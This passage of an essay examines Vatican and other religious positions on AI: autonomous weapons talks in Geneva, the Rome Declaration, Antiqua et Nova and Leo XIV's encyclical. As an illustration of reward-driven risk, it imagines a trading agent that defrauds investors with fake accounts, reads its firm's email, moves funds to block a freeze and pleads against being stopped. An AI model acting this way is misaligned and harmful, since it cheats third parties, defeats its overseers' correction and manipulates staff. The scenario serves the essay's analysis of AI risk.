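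The time criterion is harder to apply. An officer who reviews two hundred buildings in ten hours has three minutes for each, without a break. That may be enough to read a summary, but hardly enough to find out whether a phone has changed hands. Leo gives no minimum time. The Holy See came closer to a usable test in a working paper for the CCW in November 2026. According to Vatican News' *Santa Sede*, the paper requires that officers have a real chance to question a recommendation and refuse to use force. If the pace of operations rules this out, their supervision is only nominal. An inspector could look for signs of nominal supervision, such as an officer who approves 199 of every 200 strikes.

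As for civilians, if only 5 percent of the list were wrong, the army could attack ten wrong buildings a day. The criterion also covers some correctly identified targets, such as a fighter asleep in a house full of children. Leo sets no acceptable error rate, and some of his allies distrust the idea of having one. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that talk of "acceptable risk" can hide what people are deciding. Many AI safety advocates are used to estimating probabilities and would find that objection strange.

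This imaginary system is not an autonomous weapon, because an officer approves every strike, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it. The encyclical's criteria do cover it, and here they are better than a simple ban, because an army can add an approval button without giving the person who presses it any real control.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference, where they could decide to start formal treaty negotiations. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, had called it "the clearest path available", as Silverman reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026). On 30 October, at the Pontifical Academy for Life's meeting on AI, Leo encouraged the governments to move towards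 a ban.

The Holy See's working paper proposed a moratorium and a permanent treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the moratorium would cover "the development and use" of these weapons, with a specific prohibition on those that target human beings or can be expected to cause accidental casualties. The treaty would regulate the rest, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

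The clause on accidental casualties could make the ban very wide, because almost any explosive weapon can kill a bystander. A strict reading might permit little more than systems that shoot down missiles over open sea. *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*, National Catholic Register's report on the 2024 talks, notes that governments also have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Without a definition, an army could claim that its weapons fall outside the treaty.

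In the working paper, the Holy See also argues that requiring armies to obey the existing laws of war, which it accepts, does not settle whether they may delegate killing at all. It appeals to the Martens clause, a long-standing provision under which the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no treaty rule applies. The clause gives a religious body an obvious role, since it can claim to express part of the public conscience. But Payne dates the paper to 19 November, the fourth day of a five-day conference, so it probably did more to put the Holy See's position on record than to influence the negotiations.

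The conference ended without a mandate for a binding treaty. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, says that over 100 countries wanted new law and that the eventual instrument may not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributes the outcome to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. Campaigners also blamed the United States.

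Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement" and urged governments to start work at once on the strongest instrument they could get (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a leading AI safety organisation, complained that governments had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". The institute and the Holy See want nearly the same thing, at least on this subject.

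### Can the major powers simply ignore it?

The events in Geneva support the view that the powers with the most advanced weapons can ignore a pope. Russia called limits premature before the conference began, according to HeadTopics' *UN Geneva Conference Deliberates on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Regulations* (2026), and nothing Leo said changed its position. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and called the pope "terrible for Foreign Policy" (IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026)). Leo concedes in the encyclical that the treaty banning nuclear weapons may remain largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have not accepted it.

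Supporters of a treaty reply that norms come first. They argue that if most countries agree that letting machines choose human targets is shameful, governments that do it will damage their reputations, and some will hold back even without signing the treaty. They often cite blinding lasers, which the CCW's parties banned in 1995 before armies had made much use of them. Leo also answers the charge of naivety, calling it "false realism" to treat war as inevitable. He recommends a "healthy realism" that starts from interests and constraints and works towards "verifiable guarantees".

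The ban on blinding lasers is a weaker precedent than it looks, because armies could give up those lasers without losing much, whereas many now regard autonomous drones as essential. Activists believe that some drones have already struck targets independently, although widespread use has not begun. Opposition in the General Assembly votes rose from three countries to six in a year, which is still a tiny minority but does not show a strengthening norm.

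A norm could still matter if the majority left the CCW and negotiated a treaty in a forum where Russia had no veto. The Holy See could join such a treaty, and its diplomats would probably have more influence on medium-sized countries than on Moscow. Six of the seven governments behind the Geneva proposal represent historically Catholic countries, but this does not show that the Vatican influenced them, because Italy and Poland were not sponsors and several of the seven have long promoted disarmament for their own reasons. For the next few years, the sceptics are likely to be right about the armies that matter most.

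### The Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo

The Holy See had more success in July 2026 as a convener. More than 200 people attended the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War from 14 to 16 July. The assembly met for the first two days at Borgo Laudato Si', in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, and on the last day at Rome's city hall. *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026) reports that more than 30 Nobel laureates took part and that the main organiser was the Domus Communis Foundation, chaired by Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi.

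The guest list was unusually broad. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) mentions experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside nuclear specialists and leaders of several faiths. OSV News lists the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory among the co-sponsors and reports that a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences took part. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, doubted that anyone but the Vatican could have assembled such a group. He also said that he can reach perhaps a million people, while the pope can reach two billion (Religion Watch's *On/File*, 2026), a figure well above the Church's own membership.

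On 16 July the participants signed a text commonly called the Rome Declaration. Its correct title, taken from the text itself, is *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), with the subtitle "A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons". Reports give different versions of the title. *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* (Castellano Lubov, 2026) gives a long one that begins "Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace" and lists autonomous weapons and "New Digital Protocols". That version fits the contents less well, because the declaration never mentions autonomous weapons by name.

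More than 200 people signed the Rome declaration, according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI*. They included two Nobel Peace Prize winners, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege (The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026)). The declaration commits only its signers, not the Holy See or the AI companies whose experts attended.

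Its six principles contain several demands that an AI safety advocate would recognise:

| Subject | What the signers demand | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | Nobody should start, and no government should permit, fully automated self-improvement without means to monitor and halt it | Whether a little human involvement would exempt a project |
| Pace of development | Governments and companies should make a coordinated slowdown possible, using verification and evaluations | When to slow down, and by how much |
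| Developers' duties | Companies should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models depart from them | Who would enforce this |
| Nuclear launch | No automated system should make the final decision, and a treaty should prohibit "reckless integration" of AI | What counts as reckless |
| Nuclear arsenals | Governments should negotiate their verifiable elimination within a fixed period | How long that period should be |

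The first of these is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds another, until people can no longer follow or correct the process. It goes further than anything in the Rome Call. But the signers did not ask for a ban on superintelligence, and a company could comply by keeping a working off switch and a team to watch the system.

Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on governments turning it into rules. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged that a similar appeal in September 2025 was unlikely to change policy, largely because of American opposition. Santos signed both, so adding up the signatures on successive appeals overstates how many people support them. Less than two weeks after the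 Rome signing, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The timing suggests a possible link, but Clarke gives no evidence that the assembly prompted the request.

### Religious warnings about AI in nuclear systems

Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, communications and people a government uses to detect an attack and order a launch. AI could be used well before the launch decision, to sort radar and satellite data, judge whether an apparent attack is real, or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might then rely on a warning that nobody has time to check. A person would make the final decision, as the Rome Declaration demands, but a false alarm could still lead to war.

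For this reason, a rule about who launches the weapons isn't enough. *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), an account by Pugwash, one of the organising partners, reports that how to define meaningful human control was a recurrent theme of the meeting. The signers partly addressed the problem by asking governments to lengthen decision times and abandon launch-on-warning postures. Leo's time criterion supports the same approach, although he wrote it about AI in war generally.

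At the signing, Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar for Rome, said that no algorithm belongs at the centre of decisions on which humanity's survival depends. Pacho had told the Conference on Disarmament in February that nuclear weapons pose an "existential threat" and that deterrence rests on an irrational belief (Vatican News' *Holy See*). *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) reports that religious groups are renewing their calls for disarmament as AI complicates the nuclear danger. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, which leaves these groups few treaties to build on.

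Religious leaders and arms-control experts can agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions while disagreeing about deterrence. An expert who thinks deterrence prevents war wants safer nuclear forces, but the Holy See wants nuclear weapons eliminated and would not regard a well-controlled arsenal as a solution.

### Would a weapons treaty prevent loss of control?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to prevent loss of control over advanced AI. It would not limit the training of more capable models or require companies to test them for dangerous abilities. Many of the weapons it covered would need only modest AI, since a drone can recognise a tank and dive at it without being able to plan. A powerful system that escaped its developers' control could do enormous damage through computer networks without using weapons.

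A treaty requiring a person to authorise each weapon's use could reduce the risk of disaster from a misaligned AI system that broke into military networks, because the system would have fewer weapons it could use on its own. But this protection would depend on compliance by the armies with the most autonomous weapons, and their governments are the least willing to accept a treaty.

The working paper also warns that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation. Such a loss of human control would not require superintelligence or a machine that seeks power. Two fairly simple systems might be enough if each reacted to the other faster than their commanders could intervene. A treaty that required effective human control of each attack would address this danger directly.

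The Holy See's broader proposals are more relevant to the danger that AI safety advocates fear most. Leo's rule against entrusting "otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines could cover giving them control of a power grid or an AI laboratory as well as a weapon. In Geneva the Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international AI organisation, and suggested studying a body to oversee peaceful uses of AI, modelled on the institutions that monitor activities in outer space. Such a body could in principle inspect the companies that build the most capable models, but the CCW, where the Holy See made the suggestion, has authority only over weapons.

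## Antiqua et Nova and the argument that machines do not think as persons do

The Holy See objects to autonomous weapons partly because it believes that no machine can make a moral judgement. It defends that belief most fully in *Antiqua et Nova*, a 117-paragraph note on how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education issued the note on 28 January 2025, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose account of the mind it largely follows. Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, who head the two departments, signed it with their secretaries. Leo XIV restated its main claim in paragraph 99 of his encyclical, which carries more authority than the note.

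Bishop Paul Tighe, one of the signers, explained the origins of *Antiqua et Nova* in CBCEW's *Bishop Tighe*, an interview on the website of the Catholic bishops of England and Wales. Bishops visiting Rome had asked for guidance, and ChatGPT had made the subject urgent. The departments gathered about ten years of Church reflection into one text, which Tighe called "not the final word". They also drew on *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, a book by a Vatican research group whose members include Noreen Herzfeld. Commonweal describes the book as a discussion guide for Catholics and non-Catholics. Notes from the doctrinal department often correct errors, but *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary, observes that this one is mainly meant to orient readers, including those who don't believe.

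*Antiqua et Nova* begins by comparing what "intelligence" means in computing and in Christian thought. It then turns to moral responsibility and applies its conclusions to ten areas, from schools and hospitals to war and worship. The later chapters depend heavily on the opening comparison.

### The argument in five steps

The Vatican reasons roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person. Body and soul form a single nature, so the mind is not a program that happens to run in a body (paragraphs 10 and 16).
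2. People come to understand things by living among others. They learn from their senses and emotions, from an illness or a reconciliation (18, 31 and 33).
3. Human intelligence seeks truth for its own sake, and ultimately seeks God. It includes contemplation, which has no purpose beyond itself (21 to 23 and 29).
4. Engineers call a system intelligent if it produces appropriate responses, however it produces them. AI does this by calculating over data (11 and 30).
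5. The word "intelligence" therefore has different senses when people apply it to humans and to AI. AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think" (12).

Aquinas discussed words like "healthy," which people apply to both a man and his medicine, but to the medicine only because it helps make the man healthy. Antiqua et Nova similarly concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (35). In a footnote, it accepts the claim that machines "think" as long as this means that they calculate.

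The point about bodies is weaker than it looks, because a robot with cameras and touch sensors has a body of sorts and can learn from what happens to it. In the departments' view, the robot still lacks a soul, to which they attribute the intellect's capacity for transcendence (17). *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural* (2022) draws on Aquinas's argument that the intellect is immaterial because people can form universal concepts by abstraction. A child who has seen a few triangles forms a concept that covers triangles of every size, although each triangle on paper has a particular size. Aquinas thought that nothing material could hold such a concept, because material things are always particular.

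A computer scientist could reply that image classifiers also recognise triangles that were not in their training data. A follower of Aquinas would answer that sorting pictures is different from knowing what a triangle is. It's hard to think of an experiment that would settle this, so the argument is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do.

In *Antiqua et nova*, Filipović, a Catholic social ethicist in Vienna, generally admires the note's account of the person. But he argues that people only ever approach truth with the help of tools, so human knowledge and technology are harder to separate than the departments suggest.

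### What AI researchers mean by intelligence

AI researchers usually define intelligence by results. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots, so they refused to tie it to particular senses, goals or hardware. In words, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

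$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment such as a game or a market, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. Nobody can compute K in general, so this is a definition and not a practical test. The definition does not mention consciousness, a body or understanding.

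*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this definition among the closest to a consensus. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) likewise define AGI by capabilities rather than processes, and conclude that an AGI need not be conscious or understand anything in a human-like way. In their scheme, a "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses tests designed for people to compare AI with a well-educated adult, and scores each system from 0 to 100 percent.

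Not all researchers accept this approach. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) says the field is divided over the choice between human-like processes and outcomes. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thought is not truly general either, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

Although they use different terms, the Vatican departments and Morris and colleagues both accept that an AGI could perform well without thinking as people do. They disagree about whether such performance should be called intelligence. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* argues that intelligence without an objective would have no observable consequences. A nun's silent prayer would add nothing to her score on such a measure, but the departments consider contemplation essential to intelligence.

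The functional definition is the right one for judging how dangerous a system is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that it "measures what matters for control". If two agents in the same environment have incompatible goals, the one better at achieving goals will typically win, regardless of its inner life.

### A dangerous agent that understands nothing

Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, proposed testing AI by giving a system $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues warn that making profit the only target could introduce alignment risks.

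Suppose a firm runs this test for six months and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. The agent estimates that an honest online shop might turn the $100,000 into $150,000. It also considers spending $80,000 on an obscure digital token and $20,000 on thousands of fake accounts that praise it. If the price rises thirteenfold, the agent can sell its tokens for $1.04 million, and the people who bought last will lose most of their money. Nobody asked the agent to defraud anyone, but it chooses this plan because the expected score is higher and honesty isn't part of the score.

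In the fourth month an employee notices the fake accounts and writes to a colleague that she will freeze the agent's funds. The agent can read the firm's email. It predicts that a freeze would leave the balance at $300,000, while moving the money out of the firm's reach would keep the $1 million possible, so it moves the money. To do this, it needs only a fairly accurate model of how people behave, a way to compare plans, and access to the bank and the internet. It feels no greed or fear. Its victims lose the same amount whether or not it understands money or fraud in the Vatican's sense.

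*Antiqua et Nova* states in paragraph 45 that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". This agent did so, and it still cheated people. The statement may be false of a system that learned the wrong goal in training, and checking the assigned goal would not reveal this. A theologian can still deny that the learned goal is an "end" in the full sense, which requires a will, but engineers would still have to deal with it.

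*AI and the Vatican* compares AI to a high-speed train, which is much faster than our legs but still needs someone to decide where it goes. The comparison fails for an AI agent that can choose its own direction and prevent people from controlling it. The departments are more careful, adding in the same paragraph that people may become less able to keep control as models get better at learning independently.

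### AGI and existential risk in the text

Paragraph 9 of the Vatican's note describes AGI as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It says some people expect superintelligence to follow, others fear these possibilities could "eclipse the human person", and still others welcome the change. Paragraph 104 calls AGI "hypothetical", but the note never claims that it is impossible. One footnote states that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature". Another rejects the transhumanist wish to escape the body's limits, which Leo's encyclical also criticises.

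Antiqua et Nova discusses existential risk in paragraph 101, in its part on war. It argues that machines that kill autonomously are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports that some AI researchers see a threat to the survival of entire regions or of humanity, and says this danger "demands serious attention". But paragraph 102 calls the risks "theoretical" and describes misuse by malicious people as "more immediate and pressing". Paragraph 103 asks for a clear stand against all applications of technology that inherently threaten human life and dignity.

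Antiqua et Nova doesn't connect its remark about weakening control to its discussion of extinction, which comes 56 paragraphs later. It treats extinction mainly as something that weapons might cause. The departments don't ask anyone to test, limit or postpone AGI. They do want regulatory frameworks that keep legal entities accountable for the use of AI (46), but Filipović regrets that they don't address global regulation, even in the part on war.

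### Does the argument breed complacency?

Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI is dangerous because of its competence, whether or not it is conscious. To an advocate who agrees with him, a Church that keeps telling people that machines cannot think is answering the wrong question, and listeners may conclude that such machines cannot outwit them. Alan Turing anticipated something like this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he described the "heads in the sand" objection of people who hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful.

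Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) similarly criticizes Leo's encyclical for not engaging with AI companies' belief that they are building more than a tool. It treats *Antiqua et Nova* more favorably, as evidence that the Vatican had previously discussed AGI and catastrophic risk. Tighe told his interviewer that he hoped the note took a middle ground without "apocalyptic visions". Anyone who finds apocalyptic forecasts plausible would see that hope as a sign of complacency.

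The argument doesn't logically justify complacency, because a claim about what machines are does not establish what they can do. But Antiqua et Nova sometimes moves from the first kind of claim to the second. It states in paragraph 31 that AI's logical-mathematical framework "imposes inherent limitations", and in paragraph 32 that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently" means that new models could overturn the second statement, at least as far as behaviour goes. A reader who had accepted the whole argument might then lose confidence in it or refuse to believe the new evidence.

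Some religious thinkers avoid this difficulty. Paolo Benanti holds that machines are not persons, and he has also warned, as quoted in Transformer, that superintelligence must not proceed "without sufficient oversight". The theologian Marius Dorobantu, in *Human-level, but non-humanlike* (2021), takes the possibility of human-level AI seriously and expects its mind would be very unlike ours. He locates the image of God in people's relationships more than in their intellect, so his theology would still hold if a machine became more intelligent than people.

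### Who answers for the machine

The religious argument is much more useful for questions of blame. *Antiqua et Nova* holds that only human beings are moral agents, because only they act freely and have a conscience (39). It quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine" (111). It calls for someone to be accountable at each stage of a decision that involves AI (44) and holds users responsible for the power they delegate (46).

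Under this rule, the firm in the trading example cannot excuse itself by saying that the agent invented the fraud. The person who wrote the score, the manager who granted access to the bank, and the company that trained the model would each have to answer for their part. Without such a rule, people could escape liability by delegating to a machine. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Blame would then fall on something that has no conscience and owns only the money that the law sets aside for it.

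The departments also conclude that people should keep some decisions for themselves, however good the machine is. In paragraph 74, they write that decisions about a patient's treatment should "never be delegated to AI". They don't discuss what would happen if a system made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors, in which case some patients might die because a doctor overruled it. They could reply that the doctor can consult the system as long as she makes the decision, but this would save those patients only if she usually followed its advice.

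### Could an AI deserve moral consideration?

Suppose the trading agent learns of the freeze and messages the employee, saying it is afraid and begging her not to go ahead. The Vatican's Antiqua et Nova regards AI as "a tool, not a person" (59), and denies that emotions can be reduced to phrases generated in response to prompts (61). An employee who believed this would freeze the funds without guilt. This belief is useful for safety because a system trained on human writing could produce a moving plea whether or not it felt anything.

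But Antiqua et Nova's argument that machines do not think as persons do could be wrong. Morris and colleagues point out that there is no scientific consensus on how to determine whether a machine is conscious. If some future system could suffer, people who shared the Vatican departments' certainty would be slow to notice.

The deeper argument in Antiqua et Nova, made in paragraph 34, is that human dignity does not depend on ability, so an unborn child or an unconscious patient has as much of it as anyone else. By the same reasoning, a machine cannot earn dignity by passing tests. The argument is consistent, and it protects vulnerable people from those who would value them by their work. It also means that no discovery about a machine's abilities could change this conclusion, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks the capacity to suffer is what matters morally.

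### How other traditions define a person

Turing also considered the objection that only an immortal soul can think, and that God has given such souls only to humans. He replied that this seemed to limit God's power, since an almighty God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine. Most religious writers on AI doubt that God has given souls to machines, but they disagree about what a machine would need to count as a person.

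Jewish discussion of AI has an old precedent in the golem, an artificial man. In the Talmud, Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether such a being could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer, and decided that it could not. He reasoned that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed something that could serve that purpose, and that the destruction was not murder because no woman had borne the creature. The criterion of birth matters now because a chatbot would pass Rabbi Zeira's test of speech.

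Muslim writers often start from a duty. In the Qur'an (33:72), God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it, and humanity accepts. On this view, a person is someone who must answer to God, and a machine cannot take over that obligation. Amana Raquib and colleagues, in *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (2022), judge AI by the purposes of Islamic law and by the character it helps people develop. Their approach leads to much the same limits on delegation as the Vatican's but relies less on a theory of the intellect.

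**Buddhist** thinkers differ most from the Vatican, because classical Buddhism denies that anyone has a permanent self or soul, so a machine cannot be inferior to people for lacking one. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by Thomas Doctor and colleagues, connects intelligence with care, meaning concern to relieve stress in oneself and others, and allows that artificial beings could have such care. The trading agent would do badly by that standard, because it treats other people's losses as irrelevant.

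Protestants are divided. The ERLC's 2019 evangelical statement rejects assigning human worth or moral agency to any technology. Anne Foerst, a Lutheran theologian who worked with robot builders at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *God in the Machine* (2004) that personhood depends on being accepted into a community. She was open to the idea that robots might one day belong. Her view is generous, but it would let people create a person by becoming attached to a product. Companies that sell AI companions have an obvious interest in such attachments.

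### AI as an idol

Jews, Muslims and Christians can agree more easily that nobody should worship a machine. In paragraph 105, *Antiqua et Nova* calls "substituting God for an artifact of human making" idolatry. It says that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI speaks or at least seems to. It also argues that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, since AI is a "pale reflection" of its makers. Paragraph 106 adds that AI must never be given "undue worth".

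People have tried to make AI an object of worship. Wendland (2022), in *Are machines allowed to (be able to) think?*, a speech for a Catholic convention, describes Way of the Future, a short-lived Californian church whose founder, the multimillionaire Levandowski, planned to have an AI built as its deity. Religious language about AI is more common than formal worship. Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, finds it in Silicon Valley among both AI enthusiasts and those who fear extinction.

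The departments worry about people who treat AI as an "Other" greater than themselves, with which they can share "existence and responsibilities". In practice, such people would be reluctant to overrule it. An employee who trusted the trading agent's judgement above her own would see the fake accounts, assume the system knew best, and leave the money where it was.

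## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and what it leaves out

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV repeats the claim of *Antiqua et Nova* that machines do not think as persons do, but he is more interested in power: who builds AI, who profits from it, and who decides what it may do. He signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum* on the same date (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He presented it at the Vatican on 25 May, with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, beside him.

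The encyclical is nearly 43,000 words long, and large parts of it are about war, democracy and the history of Church teaching. Michael McCarthy, a Jesuit quoted in Boston College's *Pope Leo XIV*, was struck by "how little there is about AI as such".

### A second industrial revolution

Two days after his election, Leo told the cardinals that he had taken his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, and that AI belonged to "another industrial revolution" (Angelus News' *Leo's encyclical on AI is coming* (2026)). In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII had defended fair wages and workers' associations at a time when some Catholics thought the Church should keep to the salvation of souls. The technology writer John-Clark Levin explains in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical* that before 1891 a Christian who met a hungry man mainly thought about giving him bread, but afterwards the Church also asked what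 kind of economy had left him hungry.

In his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV contrasts two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people followed a single plan to build a tower to heaven. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah gave each group its own section of the ruined wall to repair. Leo fears that AI is turning into Babel under what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the practice of deciding personal and social questions solely on the basis of efficiency, control and profit. He also extends subsidiarity, the preference for local decisions, from governments to companies because technology firms now hold so much power over daily life.

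### From "cultivated" machines to "disarmed" ones

Leo begins his discussion of AI in paragraph 98 by admitting that anything he writes on the subject may soon be out of date, and that nobody fully understands how these systems work, including the people who design them. He writes that developers have "cultivated" current AI more than they have "built" it. The developers of a language model choose its general structure, its training text and a way to score its answers, and then a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve. Nobody chooses the individual numbers the way an engineer chooses the beams of a bridge, and scientists can only partly work out from them what the system has learned.

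Levin considers this the most important fact for the public to grasp, because training can produce goals and abilities that the developers did not intend. Leo concludes that scientists should do more research and that everyone needs moral discernment, but he does not conclude that an AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend.

In paragraph 104, Leo denies that AI is morally neutral, rejecting the common defense that only a technology's use can be good or bad. He says people must also examine its design and the view of human beings that its makers put into it. Levin gives the example of a hospital system that ranks patients for expensive treatment and puts people with Down syndrome lower because their life expectancy is shorter. In Leo's view, the system is unjust even though the hospital has used it as intended and its developers may sincerely have wanted to save as many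 lives as possible.

Levin is less happy with a nearby passage, in which Leo quotes Francis's warning that automated systems know no compassion or mercy. An innocent defendant may care more about being acquitted than about whether the jury can feel compassion.

In paragraph 106, Leo writes that calling for "a slower pace in adopting AI" can be responsible care for humanity and not opposition to progress. Geo News' *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026) reported this as an appeal to slow the development of AI, but adoption and development are different. If a hospital waits two years before using a diagnostic system, it has slowed adoption, but the company that made the system can spend those two years training a much more powerful one. AI safety advocates mostly want to slow development. Paragraph 107 supports their position more, because Leo asks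 for a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating" and doesn't limit this to adoption.

In paragraph 110 Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed". He wants to keep it out of weapons, which he discusses later, and also to free it from the competition among companies and countries for better algorithms and larger datasets, which they seek in order to dominate markets or each other. He also rejects the assumption that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. At the presentation he compared AI to nuclear energy, which in his view must serve everyone.

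### Whose values should a machine follow?

In paragraph 107, Leo discusses alignment by name and argues that making machines more moral is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. He says the public must be able to discuss the ethical frameworks inside AI systems and judge them by shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, he warns, the values of those who control AI will become its "invisible infrastructure". As Levin points out, Leo's objection applies even if AI executives choose good values, because a company would still wrong people by imposing those values without giving anyone else a say.

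Alignment researchers have discussed the problem of whose wishes AI should follow for two decades, and some set it aside on purpose. Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), calls a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, a dictator's obedient surveillance system is aligned with the dictator. Christiano wanted to separate this political problem from the engineering problem of making AI follow anyone's wishes, and wasn't recommending that outcome.

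In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an answer to the political problem. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act where those idealised wishes agreed. This gives everyone's values some weight, but nobody gets to vote or argue. Leo could hardly accept it, because he wants actual communities to take part and ask questions.

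Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, is much closer to Leo. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that researchers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into machines. Anthropic tried something similar in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Roughly half the content of the public's rules overlapped with the company's own. But the exercise only partly met Leo's condition, because Anthropic designed it and could decide what to do with the outcome.

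The larger disagreement is about which problem to solve first. Leo writes as if engineers could make AI moral and the remaining danger were that the wrong people would decide what counts as moral. Many alignment researchers doubt that anyone can yet make a very capable system reliably follow any set of values, however democratically chosen. A parliament could agree on perfect principles and still lose control of a machine that had learned different ones. Leo's condition is a good one, but meeting it would not solve the technical problem.

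In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström praises paragraph 107 but thinks that large parts of the encyclical are very likely AI-generated. He cites analyses by two other writers, one of whom names Anthropic's Claude as the AI most likely used, and calls the evidence overwhelming. If he is right, a company's model may have helped write the encyclical's warning about the hidden influence of companies' models. However, software that detects AI writing can be wrong, and a pope who signs a text takes responsibility for it whoever drafted it.

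### Work and the limits of retraining

Leo discusses jobs in paragraphs 148 to 156. He warns about unemployment caused by AI and wants governments to help workers retrain and change careers. He also mentions new forms of taxation and says the wealth AI creates should reach the whole world. Elsewhere, he draws attention to the low-paid people who label training data, and he asks economists to stop treating gross domestic product as the main measure of prosperity.

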